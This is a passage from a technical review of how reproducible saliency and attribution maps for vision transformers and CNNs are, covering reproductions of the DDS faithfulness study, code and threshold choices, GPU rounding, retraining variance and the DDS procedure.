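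Kurek and colleagues emailed the original authors at the end of January, mostly with questions about implementation. The authors replied that the public code was outdated and that they would soon release the version used for the paper. Kurek's team never received it. In April they wrote again to ask for the newer code and for a meeting about the settings, but had received no answer when they finished their paper.

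They believe the newer code may have improved all the methods, which would explain why most of the original scores are higher than theirs, but they could not test this. This explanation would also have to account for why Rollout's pixel accuracy is lower in the original (0.67 against 0.72) and why the scores rise in equal steps.

### The second reproduction

Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, also reported "certain challenges" but found that the main claims hold. Both reproductions appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which gave the study by Changlani and colleagues its Reproducibility Certification.

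Both teams extended the original work. Changlani's team replaced the diffusion model inside DDS with others to examine how far the gain in robustness generalises. Kurek's team kept the diffusion model that Hu's team had used for ImageNet but combined DDS with other attribution methods. Together, the two studies therefore provide somewhat broader evidence for DDS than two runs of the same test would.

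Both teams also describe the result in terms of robustness. Changlani and colleagues summarise the original study as making vision transformers more robust to attack and then calling the robust ones faithful. Their summary is close to the objection Kurek's team raised to the study's definition of faithfulness.

Two teams reached the same answer on whether DDS improves TA's maps, which gives some confidence in that answer. But the original scores are not a reliable reference for new methods, because a method with an mIoU of 0.57 on attacked ImageNet images would rank below the original Grad-CAM and above the rebuilt TA.

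## How implementation choices change the score

Kurek and colleagues also ran the segmentation test on unperturbed images, so adversarial attacks cannot explain any difference from the 2021 scores. They ran each method once with the 2021 code from Chefer and colleagues and once with the version in the public notebook for the study by Hu and colleagues. Scores are in percent.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, 2021 paper | Pixel accuracy, 2021 code | Pixel accuracy, notebook code | mIoU, 2021 code | mIoU, notebook code | mAP, 2021 code | mAP, notebook code |
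|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 67.87 | 67.87 | 46.37 | 46.37 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 73.54 | 77.64 | 55.42 | 59.86 | 84.76 | 85.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 65.91 | 65.91 | 41.31 | 41.31 | 71.60 | 71.60 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 50.79 | 66.50 | 32.73 | 40.65 | 55.75 | 64.21 |
| TA | 79.70 | 79.72 | 79.72 | 61.99 | 61.99 | 86.02 | 86.02 |

Raw attention and TA came within 0.03 points of the published pixel accuracies, so another team could repeat the test four years later. With different code, LRP gained 15.7 points and Rollout gained 4.1. Kurek's team traced both gains to a slight difference in how the two code bases pass relevance through linear layers. The choice of relevance rule therefore changed LRP's score by more than twice the roughly 7 points that the PGD attack takes from TA.

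The higher LRP score probably reflects better maps, because mAP, which needs no threshold, also rose by 8.5 points. But neither rule is the definitive LRP rule, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "LRP".

Comparing scores across papers can therefore give even the wrong direction for an effect. Kurek and colleagues used the notebook code in their main experiments, where LRP scored 0.66 under attack. That is 15 points above the 2021 paper's unattacked score of 0.51, which suggests that the attack improved LRP, but it is almost the same as their own unattacked score of 0.665. Rollout scored 0.72 under attack, a loss of less than 2 points from the 2021 figure but almost 6 points when the code matches. The loss with matching code is close to TA's, but a reader who mixed the papers would wrongly conclude that Rollout is much more robust than TA.

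Nishankar and colleagues blame conflicting findings in this field on inconsistent perturbation baselines, datasets and masking thresholds. They standardize these by running every metric through one library. That helps, but it wouldn't have caught the LRP difference, since both of Kurek's runs used the same images, masks and scoring rules.

### Why a relevance rule would change Rollout

Rollout's published formula multiplies attention weights across layers. No relevance passes through a linear layer, so the rule for linear layers shouldn't matter.

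Towhee, an open-source machine learning library, offers a likely explanation. Its vision transformer code has an option called "rollout", which works as follows.

1. Run LRP backwards from the chosen class through the whole network.
2. In each block, take the relevance of every attention weight, set negative values to zero and average over heads.
3. Add the identity matrix and multiply the results across blocks.

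This is Rollout applied to relevance, so it changes whenever the LRP rules change. Towhee's visualization function sends full LRP, "rollout" and TA through the same relevance generator. If Hu's notebook is built similarly, a new rule for linear layers would shift its Rollout scores too. TA's score stayed at 79.72, which fits this explanation if both code bases already used the same rule for TA and the notebook ran LRP and Rollout through TA's version of the network. This explanation is an inference from a related library and needs to be checked against the notebook's code.

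Unlike the published version of Rollout, the relevance version starts from a chosen class, so it may explain a different class after an attack changes the model's prediction.

Towhee also doesn't rescale each row to add up to one. This is harmless for attention weights, but rows of relevance have unequal totals, so without rescaling some tokens count for more than others.

Other libraries do multiply attention weights but differ in the details. InterpretDL averages the heads and lets the user choose the layer where multiplication starts. OpenXAI Project's *attn rollout* lets the user choose how to combine the heads and discards part of the attention before adding the identity matrix. It also multiplies each new layer's matrix on the right, whereas Abnar and Zuidema put later layers on the left. If its list of layers runs from first to last, as a forward pass would record it, this reverses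 the published order of multiplication and gives a different map.

### The Grad-CAM gap

Grad-CAM's pixel accuracy was 64.44% in the 2021 paper and 65.91% in both of Kurek's reruns. Its mIoU rose from 40.82% to 41.31%, and its mAP was 71.60% every time. Since the code was identical, Kurek and colleagues suspected that the hardware caused the differences.

The equal mAP makes it doubtful that rounding differences between machines caused the 1.5-point gap in pixel accuracy. Average precision depends on the order of the pixels, so agreement to two decimals over 4,276 images suggests that the maps ranked their pixels in almost the same way. Rounding would have had to change pixel accuracy without disturbing that order, and have almost no effect on TA, which also uses gradients but differed by only 0.02 points.

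The change must therefore come after the ranking, when the code turns a map into a hard segmentation. Ordinary brightness scaling can't explain it, because the threshold is the map's mean and scales with the map. A different threshold rule for all methods is also unlikely. According to the instructions for a copy of Chefer's code listed on Ecosyste.ms, one script runs the segmentation test for whichever method the user selects. A new threshold rule in that script should have shifted the scores for raw attention and Rollout, but those scores stayed the same.

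That leaves empty maps as the best candidate. Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, so if every cell is negative, the whole map becomes zero. Every pixel then equals the mean, and the label depends on whether the code selects pixels "above" the mean or "at or above" it. Rescaling such a map to run from 0 to 1 also divides zero by zero. The result can depend on the library version, so identical source code could give different segmentations. Average precision would not change as long as the code treated all the pixels as tied.

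A rough calculation shows the numbers are plausible. If the object fills 30% of an average image, relabelling an empty map from all object to all background raises that image's pixel accuracy from 30% to 70%. About 157 empty maps, or 3.7% of the dataset, would therefore produce a gap of 1.47 points. If the code pools pixels over all images, mIoU would rise by about 0.4 points, close to the observed 0.49. The mIoU estimate depends heavily on the assumed object size, so it shows only that the explanation is consistent with the results.

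The effect of empty maps on the score is still an inference. Counting the empty maps would test it directly, as would scoring the dataset twice, first with every empty map set to background and then with every one set to object. Hardware could still contribute if two machines resolve the same tie differently.

### Layer, class and threshold

Papers that apply Grad-CAM to a transformer do not always name the layer they use. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers have adapted the method, describes a segmentation paper that weights an attention map by the gradient of an image-text matching loss but never identifies the layer or the attention matrix of any single head. Because a loss falls as the match improves, its gradient has the opposite sign to that of a score, and applying a ReLU without flipping the sign would keep the evidence against the match.

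The choice of layer can determine whether the map is usable at all. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge applied Grad-CAM to the attention blocks of a ViT-B/16 that they had fine-tuned on photographs of food. They report that most maps looked like nonsense. The few coherent maps came from particular blocks, and the best block varied between images. They also describe the map as 16 by 16 cells instead of 14 by 14, so they may have confused the size of a patch with the number of patches per side.

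*LeGrad* tested Grad-CAM at every layer on OpenImagesV7, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the layer with the best result. This favours the baseline, but the score is then a maximum over layers, so someone who picks a layer in advance should expect a lower one. Methods that combine several layers require a similar choice about which layers to include. Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, proposes leaving out the first few, and reports that GenAtt, until then the leading method of its kind, fell behind baselines such as Grad-CAM on one large transformer.

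The 2021 code has a switch for choosing between the predicted and the true class. On clean images, this choice changed TA's area in Chefer's positive perturbation test by only one point. The two classes are the same whenever the network is right, which is most of the time on clean images but almost never after a successful attack.

Several settings often change together. *LeGrad* used the same 4,276 images as the 2021 paper but explained the true class, set the threshold at 0.5 instead of the mean, and used OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

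| Method | Pixel accuracy, 2021 paper | Pixel accuracy, *LeGrad* | mAP, 2021 paper | mAP, *LeGrad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 65.67 | 80.24 | 76.05 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 60.63 | 84.76 | 74.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 70.27 | 71.60 | 70.30 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 52.81 | 55.68 | 54.37 |

Rollout beats Grad-CAM by 9 points in pixel accuracy in the 2021 paper but loses by almost 10 in *LeGrad*. Rollout has the higher mAP in both papers. The ranking reverses only in pixel accuracy, which requires a threshold, so the threshold is a likely cause. The model also has a large effect, since Rollout's mAP, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell by 10 points between the two papers.

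### Signs, enlargement and noise samples

*GETAM* (2021) multiplies a transformer's attention maps by the squares of their gradients, which makes negative gradients positive. Squaring improved mIoU by 2.6 points over using the gradients unchanged on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with object masks. The gain can't be credited to the handling of signs alone, because squaring also increases the relative weight of large gradients. For example, gradients of 1 and 3 become 1 and 9.

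The method used to enlarge a map can change its score even when the grid is identical. Suppose a row of four cells with values (0, 1, 0, 0) is enlarged to 16 pixels. Copying each cell into four pixels gives four pixels with a value of 1 and a mean of 0.25, so the mean threshold selects four pixels. Bilinear interpolation spreads the peak over eight pixels, which rise through 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 and then fall through the same values. The mean is still 0.25, but six pixels exceed it. If the object fills exactly the four pixels of the original cell, pixel accuracy is 1 with copying and 0.875 with interpolation. If the object fills exactly those six pixels, the two scores are reversed.

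The input image may also change size. The ViT that Kurek and colleagues used takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the diffusion model in their DDS defence was trained at 256 by 256. They don't describe how they converted between the two sizes. If the code enlarges each image for the denoiser and shrinks it afterwards, the resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which may by itself weaken the attack. Running the same resizing without the denoising would separate the two effects.

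For methods that average over random noise, using more samples leaves less randomness in the map. If the samples are independent, the random variation is divided by the square root of their number, so an average of two keeps about 71% of the variation of a single sample, and an average of ten keeps 32%. In Kurek's DDS experiments, the heatmaps shown before the attack averaged ten noisy copies of the image, and everything else averaged two. Some of the visible difference between the heatmaps before and after the attack may therefore come from the sampling.

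### A second reproduction: "Why Not Other Classes?"

The review by Eriksson and colleagues is a useful second case because its main claims survived while several details did not. It re-examines a 2022 paper by Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang, who wanted maps that show why a network chose one class over its closest rivals. Their weighted contrast takes the map $\phi^t$ for class $t$ and subtracts the maps of the other classes:

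$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

where $p_s$ is the softmax probability of class $s$. For any method that is linear in the gradient, this is the same map, up to brightness, as the one obtained by differentiating the probability instead of the raw class score $y_t$. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to its own score is $p_t(1-p_t)$, and with respect to another score $y_s$ it is $-p_t p_s$. Adding up the contributions gives

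$$\phi^t_{\text{probability}} = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\,\phi^s\right)$$

A seemingly minor programming decision, whether to start the backward pass before or after softmax, changes what the map measures. If only two classes have nonzero probability, the weighted map for one is exactly the negative of the map for the other. Eriksson and colleagues saw nearly complementary heatmaps like these. They note that others had often differentiated the probability before them, and they consider their paper more valuable as an explanation of that practice than as a new method.

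One experiment changed ImageNet images in the direction each map indicated and measured how nine networks responded. As in the original paper, the weighted maps raised the probability and the accuracy, while the ordinary gradient mainly raised the raw score. Reproducing this result required correspondence with the original authors, who confirmed that they had used a perturbation limit of 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in the paper. The paper's equation for keeping the image within the limit also contained errors. On a scale of 256 levels, 0.001 is about a quarter of a level and 0.003 about three quarters, so saving the changed image as an ordinary file would round the smaller change to zero and the larger one to a full level.

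The remaining numerical differences probably came from the networks. Eriksson and colleagues loaded the default pretrained weights that PyTorch offered at the time, which they think differed from those in the original study. A network's name alone does not identify it if a library update can replace its weights.

For the next experiment they fine-tuned VGG-16 on the CUB-200 bird photographs. The paper did not mention that its version of VGG-16 used batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. The reviewers learned this from a partial code repository they found.

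The heatmaps were the part the replication team could not match. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and for ordinary Grad-CAM the negative area exceeded the positive one in every image they selected, the opposite of what the original paper had claimed. Both teams left out the ReLU, and the reviewers suspect the difference comes from how the original team drew its maps, which the paper never described. Sign handling also caused trouble with FullGrad, another gradient-based method. When the replication team removed the absolute value, every map came out entirely negative, and only rescaling produced a picture with two colours.

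The numerical results were more reproducible than the visual ones. The reviewers kept only the pixels that a map marked as supporting a class, or only those it marked as opposing it, and replaced the rest. They then measured the probability of that class relative to the other of the top two classes. For Grad-CAM and the second most likely class, this started at 0.288.

| Pixels kept | Map starts from | Blurred fill | Zero fill | Mean-colour fill |
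|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Raw score | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.468 |
| Supporting | Probability | 0.759 | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Opposing | Raw score | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.406 |
| Opposing | Probability | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.214 |

The fill value had little effect in this experiment. Changing it moved a result by at most 0.042 across all three attribution methods and both classes, while switching from the score to the probability moved it by at least 0.090. But in the removal tests of Tomsett and colleagues, which method ranked first depended on the fill value. This may be because this experiment compares two versions of one method whose results are far apart, rather than several methods with similar results.

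In the third row, keeping only the pixels that supposedly oppose the class according to the raw-score map unexpectedly raised the class's relative probability from 0.288 to about 0.4. For the most likely class, the same procedure lowered the relative probability from 0.712 to 0.428. Removing much of an image may simply make the network's prediction between the two classes less certain, which pushes the relative probability towards 0.5.

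The probability map's advantage also depends on which images the experiment includes. Following the original paper, the reviewers used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. When they reversed this filter, that class had an average probability of 0.01. Keeping the supporting pixels and blurring the rest then gave almost the same probability for the top class with both maps, 0.981 with the raw-score map and 0.979 with the probability map. When they kept the opposing pixels instead, the probability map still did better, giving the top class a lower probability (0.351 against 0.442). Eriksson and colleagues add that the comparison favours the probability map because the test measures a probability and only that map was computed from one.

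## How hardware, random seeds and retraining change the map

Two computers running the same attribution code on the same network and image can return slightly different numbers. With fixed weights, the differences researchers have measured directly are tiny. They become large when each computer trains its own copy of the network, because the copies may then classify the same image differently. Retraining on the same computer with a new random seed can have the same effect.

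### Why the same code gives different bits

An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near $10^8$, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing, and $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Most values inside a network are sums of hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many parallel units. Splitting the sum differently changes the order of addition, and often the last digits of the result.

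*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why the order of operations varies. Parallel tasks may finish in a different order each time. NVIDIA's cuDNN library can also time several routines for the same operation at runtime and choose one, and its choice may change between runs. Programmers can force a fixed order, but the fixed order doesn't carry over to other hardware. In one experiment the review cites, a deterministic program always gave the same result on one GPU and a different, equally repeatable result on another.

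In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the arithmetic inside NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the GPU units specialised for matrix multiplication, using matrices designed to reveal one property at a time. To find the internal precision, for example, they added 1, −1 and a small power of two. The exact sum is the power of two, so the size at which the hardware stops returning it shows how many digits the hardware keeps.

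On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, a Tensor Core adds the first eight products of a 16-term sum to the running total, then adds the other eight. It aligns the numbers to the largest one and keeps 24 bits. Newer Hopper GPUs add all 16 products at once and keep 25 bits. Both cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a simulator, which let a CPU match the GPU bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

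Their introductory example is hard to reconcile with these rules. The sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 should be 0.002. An A100 (Ampere) returned 0.0020, while an L40S (Lovelace) returned 0. But Badash and colleagues found the same structure in both generations, and under their Ampere rules both cards should return 0, because anything smaller than about 0.002 is lost when added to 65,504. Perhaps the software used a different routine on each card, in which case the example doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

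Hawkeye simulates matrix multiplication in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. It doesn't yet cover convolutions, attention or complete models, so it can't recreate a whole attribution map.

### Fixed weights on five machines

In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran two pretrained convolutional networks, Inception V3 and Xception, on two GPUs and three CPUs without changing the weights. For a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten, Inception V3 gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.56762594 on a CPU and 0.56761914 on a GPU, a difference of about one part in 80,000.

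Some less likely classes differed more in relative terms, by up to one part in 2,000 for "Pomeranian". The difference also depended on the image. When the researchers removed the paws from the photograph, the gap between the two probabilities for "cocker spaniel" grew about eightfold, to 0.000057.

The paper reports the same Grad-CAM explanations on every machine, but it shows heatmaps from the pretrained networks for only three photographs and an edited copy of one of them. It gives no similarity score, so "the same" may only mean that the heatmaps looked alike. Grad-CAM also tends to hide small differences, because it averages gradients over a whole feature map and produces a coarse grid. A plain gradient map might have differed more.

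### Where a tiny difference could grow

Several steps in attacking and scoring a map could turn a difference in the sixth decimal place into a visible one. The calculations below show that this can happen, but Leventi-Peetz and Östreich did not run attacks or compute map scores, so their results don't show how often it does.

PGD moves each colour value by a full step in the direction of the gradient's sign, however small the gradient is. If one machine computes a gradient of $10^{-9}$ and another computes $-10^{-9}$, the usual step of 2/255 moves the value up two levels on one machine and down two on the other. Suppose the gradients follow a bell curve around zero, and the two machines' results differ by a random error 100,000 times smaller than a typical gradient. The gradient's sign then differs for about one colour value in 300,000, or one for every two images of 224 by 224 pixels. If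 the error is only 1,000 times smaller, the sign differs for about 48 values per image.

Each sign change also alters the gradients at the next step, so the two attacked images can drift further apart over ten steps. They may still harm the prediction equally. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack, the perturbations differed but reached almost the same loss.

Some attribution methods include a sign step when computing the map. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends a method that adds up gradients along the path of an adversarial attack. A rounding difference can change that path, and therefore the map, even when nobody is attacking the model.

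Switching between a CPU and a GPU could also reverse the order of two nearly tied classes. In the spaniel photograph, "Lhasa" stayed above "Pomeranian", but only by 0.0000144 on the CPU and 0.0000107 on the GPU. If the two most likely classes swap, code that explains the predicted class will produce a map for a different class.

Swapping the 1,000th- and 1,001st-ranked pixels of a map changes its top-1,000 overlap by only 0.001. Exact ties can change it more. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets large areas to zero, so a map may have only 600 positive pixels. The sorting routine must then choose the other 400 from thousands of zeros. Two routines that break ties differently could give two identical maps an overlap of 0.6.

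Dividing by a number close to zero can magnify any error. If the denominator in Grad-CAM++ is close enough to zero, rounding alone could reverse the sign of a very large weight. LRP also divides by a layer's outputs, though its small constant $\varepsilon$ gives some protection against this error.

### Training on different machines

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich also trained a small convolutional network on 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They fixed every random seed they could find, including those for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and for flipping, rotating and zooming the images. Repeated training on one machine gave exactly the same weights, but training on a different machine changed them. The first weight they printed was −0.0011 on a GPU and −0.0220 on a CPU. Accuracy was 0.849 on the GPU and 0.836 on the CPU.

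The GPU-trained network labelled a test photograph of a chow, a breed of dog, "dog" with 88% confidence, while the CPU-trained network labelled it "cat" with 76% confidence. Their Grad-CAM maps also differed, but the maps are for different labels, so the comparison doesn't show how far they would differ if the networks agreed. It also uses only one photograph.

The results diverged even without a GPU. The researchers trained a small version of Xception on two CPUs with different numbers of cores, and one copy classified the chow correctly while the other labelled it a cat with 100% confidence. They report exact agreement only between similar CPUs with the same number of cores. A likely reason is that the number of cores determines how the program divides its sums.

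Training magnifies rounding differences because a slightly different weight changes the next gradient, which changes the next weight, and so on for thousands of updates. Gundersen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs ended with test accuracies from 9% to 99%. The worst run presumably failed, so this range is a poor guide to typical variation.

Making training exactly repeatable can also slow it down or require changes to the network. On one CPU, the small Xception took 52 seconds per pass through the training images with many threads and 330 seconds with a single thread. To make training repeatable on a GPU, the researchers had to replace one type of convolution and remove the skip connections, which left a substantially different network.

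### Retrained copies on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how much saliency maps change when a network is retrained. They used two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. On each set, they trained Inception V3 twice and DenseNet121, another convolutional network, once. All the classifiers performed well, with AUROCs from 0.889 to 0.940.

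Arun and colleagues compared eight attribution methods using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical maps. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image. Guided backpropagation suppresses negative gradients during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The table gives the mean SSIM where the paper's text states it. For the other methods, it shows whether they passed the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.5.

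| Method | Pneumothorax, retrained copy | Pneumothorax, other architecture | Pneumonia, retrained copy | Pneumonia, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
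| Integrated Gradients | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | below 0.5 | 0.169 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | below 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

For comparison, Arun and colleagues trained pairs of networks to locate the disease directly. The outputs of two copies of U-Net, which outlines regions, had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax. Those of two copies of RetinaNet, which draws boxes, had an SSIM of 0.802 on pneumonia, slightly less than XRAI. Both copies in each pair are trained to reproduce the same outlines or boxes drawn by doctors, while a classifier is trained only on the diagnosis and has no target map. The comparison is fair if a hospital wants to locate disease, but it doesn't show that the attribution maps are unfaithful.

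The threshold of 0.5 means little by itself, because some methods give similar maps for almost any two images. For another test, Arun and colleagues computed the SSIM between maps of randomly paired X-rays, and between a trained network's map and the map from the same network with random weights. These figures provide baselines for comparison with the retraining results.

| Maps compared | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
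|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, retrained copy | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, random weights | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |
| Different X-rays, same network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two separately trained copies of a network were less alike than its maps of different X-rays from one copy. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two trained copies were barely more alike than its maps of different X-rays, and its maps were most alike when one of the two networks had random weights. Much of XRAI's apparent repeatability therefore seems to come from how it divides the image into regions, which doesn't depend on what the network learned.

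Arun and colleagues tested only one retrained copy per dataset. The spread they report, such as ±0.092 for XRAI on pneumothorax, measures variation between X-rays, not between training runs. Both copies started from the same kind of ImageNet-pretrained weights, with only the final layer replaced. Copies trained from scratch might differ more.

The best method may also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In a shorter paper on the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used Spearman's rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures, ahead of XRAI's. The trained networks may have differed between the two papers as well, which could also explain the different result.

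### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Maps from two accurate networks may differ because the networks rely on different evidence. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a pneumothorax. One network could learn to recognise the tube and another the edge of the collapsed lung, and a faithful method would then highlight different places for each network.

Models can give identical outputs on all the data and still receive different attributions. Suppose each image has two pixels, and their values are always equal in the data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ then give the same output on every image. At (1, 1), however, gradient times input assigns them the attributions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), so the second pixel counts towards the output in the second model and against it in the third.

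Real models that perform almost identically can have conflicting explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Brunet and colleagues (2022) in which models of nearly equal accuracy assigned attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Müller and colleagues (2023) that trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset. The models' explanations still disagreed significantly.

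Spieker and colleagues trained 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks on driving scenes and found substantial disagreement between the explanations, although accuracy was similar within each group. The explanations ranked relations between road users, such as distance, rather than pixels, so the result supports the view that similarly accurate models can produce different explanations but doesn't show how much saliency maps would differ.

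*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates the sources of randomness in newer experiments on images. The researchers trained 100 copies of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in each of four settings: varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training images, only the dropout pattern, or all three. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, but for up to about half of the test images, at least two models of similar accuracy predicted different classes.

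This figure overstates how common the disagreement is, because an image counts even if only one model out of 100 differs from the rest. The comparison of maps included only pairs of models that predicted the same class for the image, but the maps still differed for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion. Counting only models within 0.1 points of the best accuracy, instead of 3 points, hardly changed the overlap between maps, so choosing equally accurate models is not enough to get matching explanations.

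On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally made the maps differ most, but on images the three sources of variation had much more similar effects. Changing the order of the training images is a small disturbance, since the network starts from the same weights and sees the same data. If this is enough to produce different maps, rounding differences between machines might be too, which would fit the results from the Federal Office.

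### Can hardware explain a gap of one or two points?

A gap of one or two points is unremarkable when two teams train their networks separately. It is much harder to explain when both teams use the same pretrained weights, as in the case of Kurek and colleagues, who suggested hardware as a possible cause of their 1.5-point Grad-CAM gap.

A gap of 1.5 points in pixel accuracy means that about 740 more of the 50,176 pixels in each image are labelled correctly. Suppose the map's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and hardware changes each of them by at most 0.00001 relative to the threshold. Then only about one pixel per image is close enough to the threshold for its label to change. Real maps may have more values near the threshold, but to produce the gap they would need hundreds of times as many, and nearly all the label changes would have to improve accuracy on the same machine.

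Different number formats could cause larger errors. Kurek and colleagues used half of an A100 GPU, which supports TF32, a format with 10 binary digits after the leading one instead of the usual 23. PyTorch versions 1.7 to 1.11 used TF32 by default for matrix multiplication on such cards. If TF32 changed map values by 0.001, about 100 pixels per image could get a different label. Even if every change improved the score, it would rise by only 0.2 points.

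The other methods in the same rerun give a more direct check of hardware's effect. With the 2021 code and no attack, the scores for raw attention, Rollout and Transformer Attribution were within 0.03 points of the published ones, despite any changes in hardware and software since then. LRP differed by 0.3 points, perhaps because it involves division. These are single runs, and opposite errors may have cancelled out, but they suggest that hardware usually changes scores by far less than a full point.

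Rounding differences between machines have more chance to grow during an attack, but averaging over many images removes most of their effect. Suppose the same attack, run on two machines, diverges so much that each image's pixel accuracy changes at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over the 4,276 images of ImageNet-Segmentation would typically change by about 0.15 points. The same calculation applies when a new random seed changes the attack's starting points.

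Hardware is therefore an unlikely cause of a gap this large at fixed weights, unless it triggers a change that shifts the results for many images in the same direction. A different rule for ties or empty maps could do this. To test whether rounding causes the gap, a team could compute the maps on both machines in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would almost certainly be something other than rounding.

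## Methods that make maps more stable

Researchers stabilise attribution maps by cleaning the image before the network classifies it, by averaging maps over noisy copies, or by training the network differently. Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), the defence that Hu and colleagues tested on vision transformers, combines cleaning with noisy copies. Its mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations far smaller than those in the attacks they tested.

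### DDS step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. At time step $t$ of its noise schedule, an image $x$ becomes $\sqrt{a_t}\,x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1-a_t$, where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. DDS uses a pretrained model of this kind.

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, by default 8/255, and find the time step $t^*$ at which $(1-a_{t^*})/a_{t^*} = \sigma^2$.
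2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.
3. Multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_{t^*}}$.
4. Run the denoiser, set to time $t^*$.
5. Pass the cleaned image to the transformer and compute the prediction and the map.
6. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the maps.

The equation in step 1 ensures that the noise variance after step 3, $a_{t^*}\sigma^2$, equals $1-a_{t^*}$, the variance the denoiser is trained to remove.

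Hu and colleagues report a time step of 45, which doesn't fit this equation. Their schedule's increments grow linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so with $\sigma = 8/255$ the equation gives $t^* \approx 6$, or 16 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. Even on the wider pixel scale, step 45 corresponds to about two and a half times as much noise as DDS adds. A denoiser set for too much noise probably smooths away more of the image, and perhaps more of the attack.

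It is also unclear whether the denoiser takes 45 steps or makes one jump, though the reported timings suggest a single pass through the diffusion model. Each image takes 0.318 seconds for $t^* = 8$ and 0.333 seconds for $t^* = 193$. If every step required its own pass, the second time should be about 24 times the first.

In step 6, the paper's algorithm averages the attention vectors. According to the implementation notes, the code instead drops the lowest 10% of each map, takes the maximum at every position and rescales the result. If two copies give a patch 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.8. The average becomes more stable with more copies, while the maximum still depends only on the copy with the highest value.

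### The definition of a faithful ViT

Hu and colleagues call a transformer faithful at an image $x$ if two conditions hold for every image $x'$ within a distance $R$:

$$V_k\big(f(x'), f(x)\big) \ge \beta, \qquad D\big(\bar y(x), \bar y(x')\big) \le \gamma$$

$V_k$ is the top-$k$ overlap between the two attention vectors. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$, at least eight of the ten highest-ranked patches must stay in the top ten. $D$ measures how far the class probabilities $\bar y$ have moved. It is the Rényi divergence, which for two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ and an order $\alpha > 1$ is

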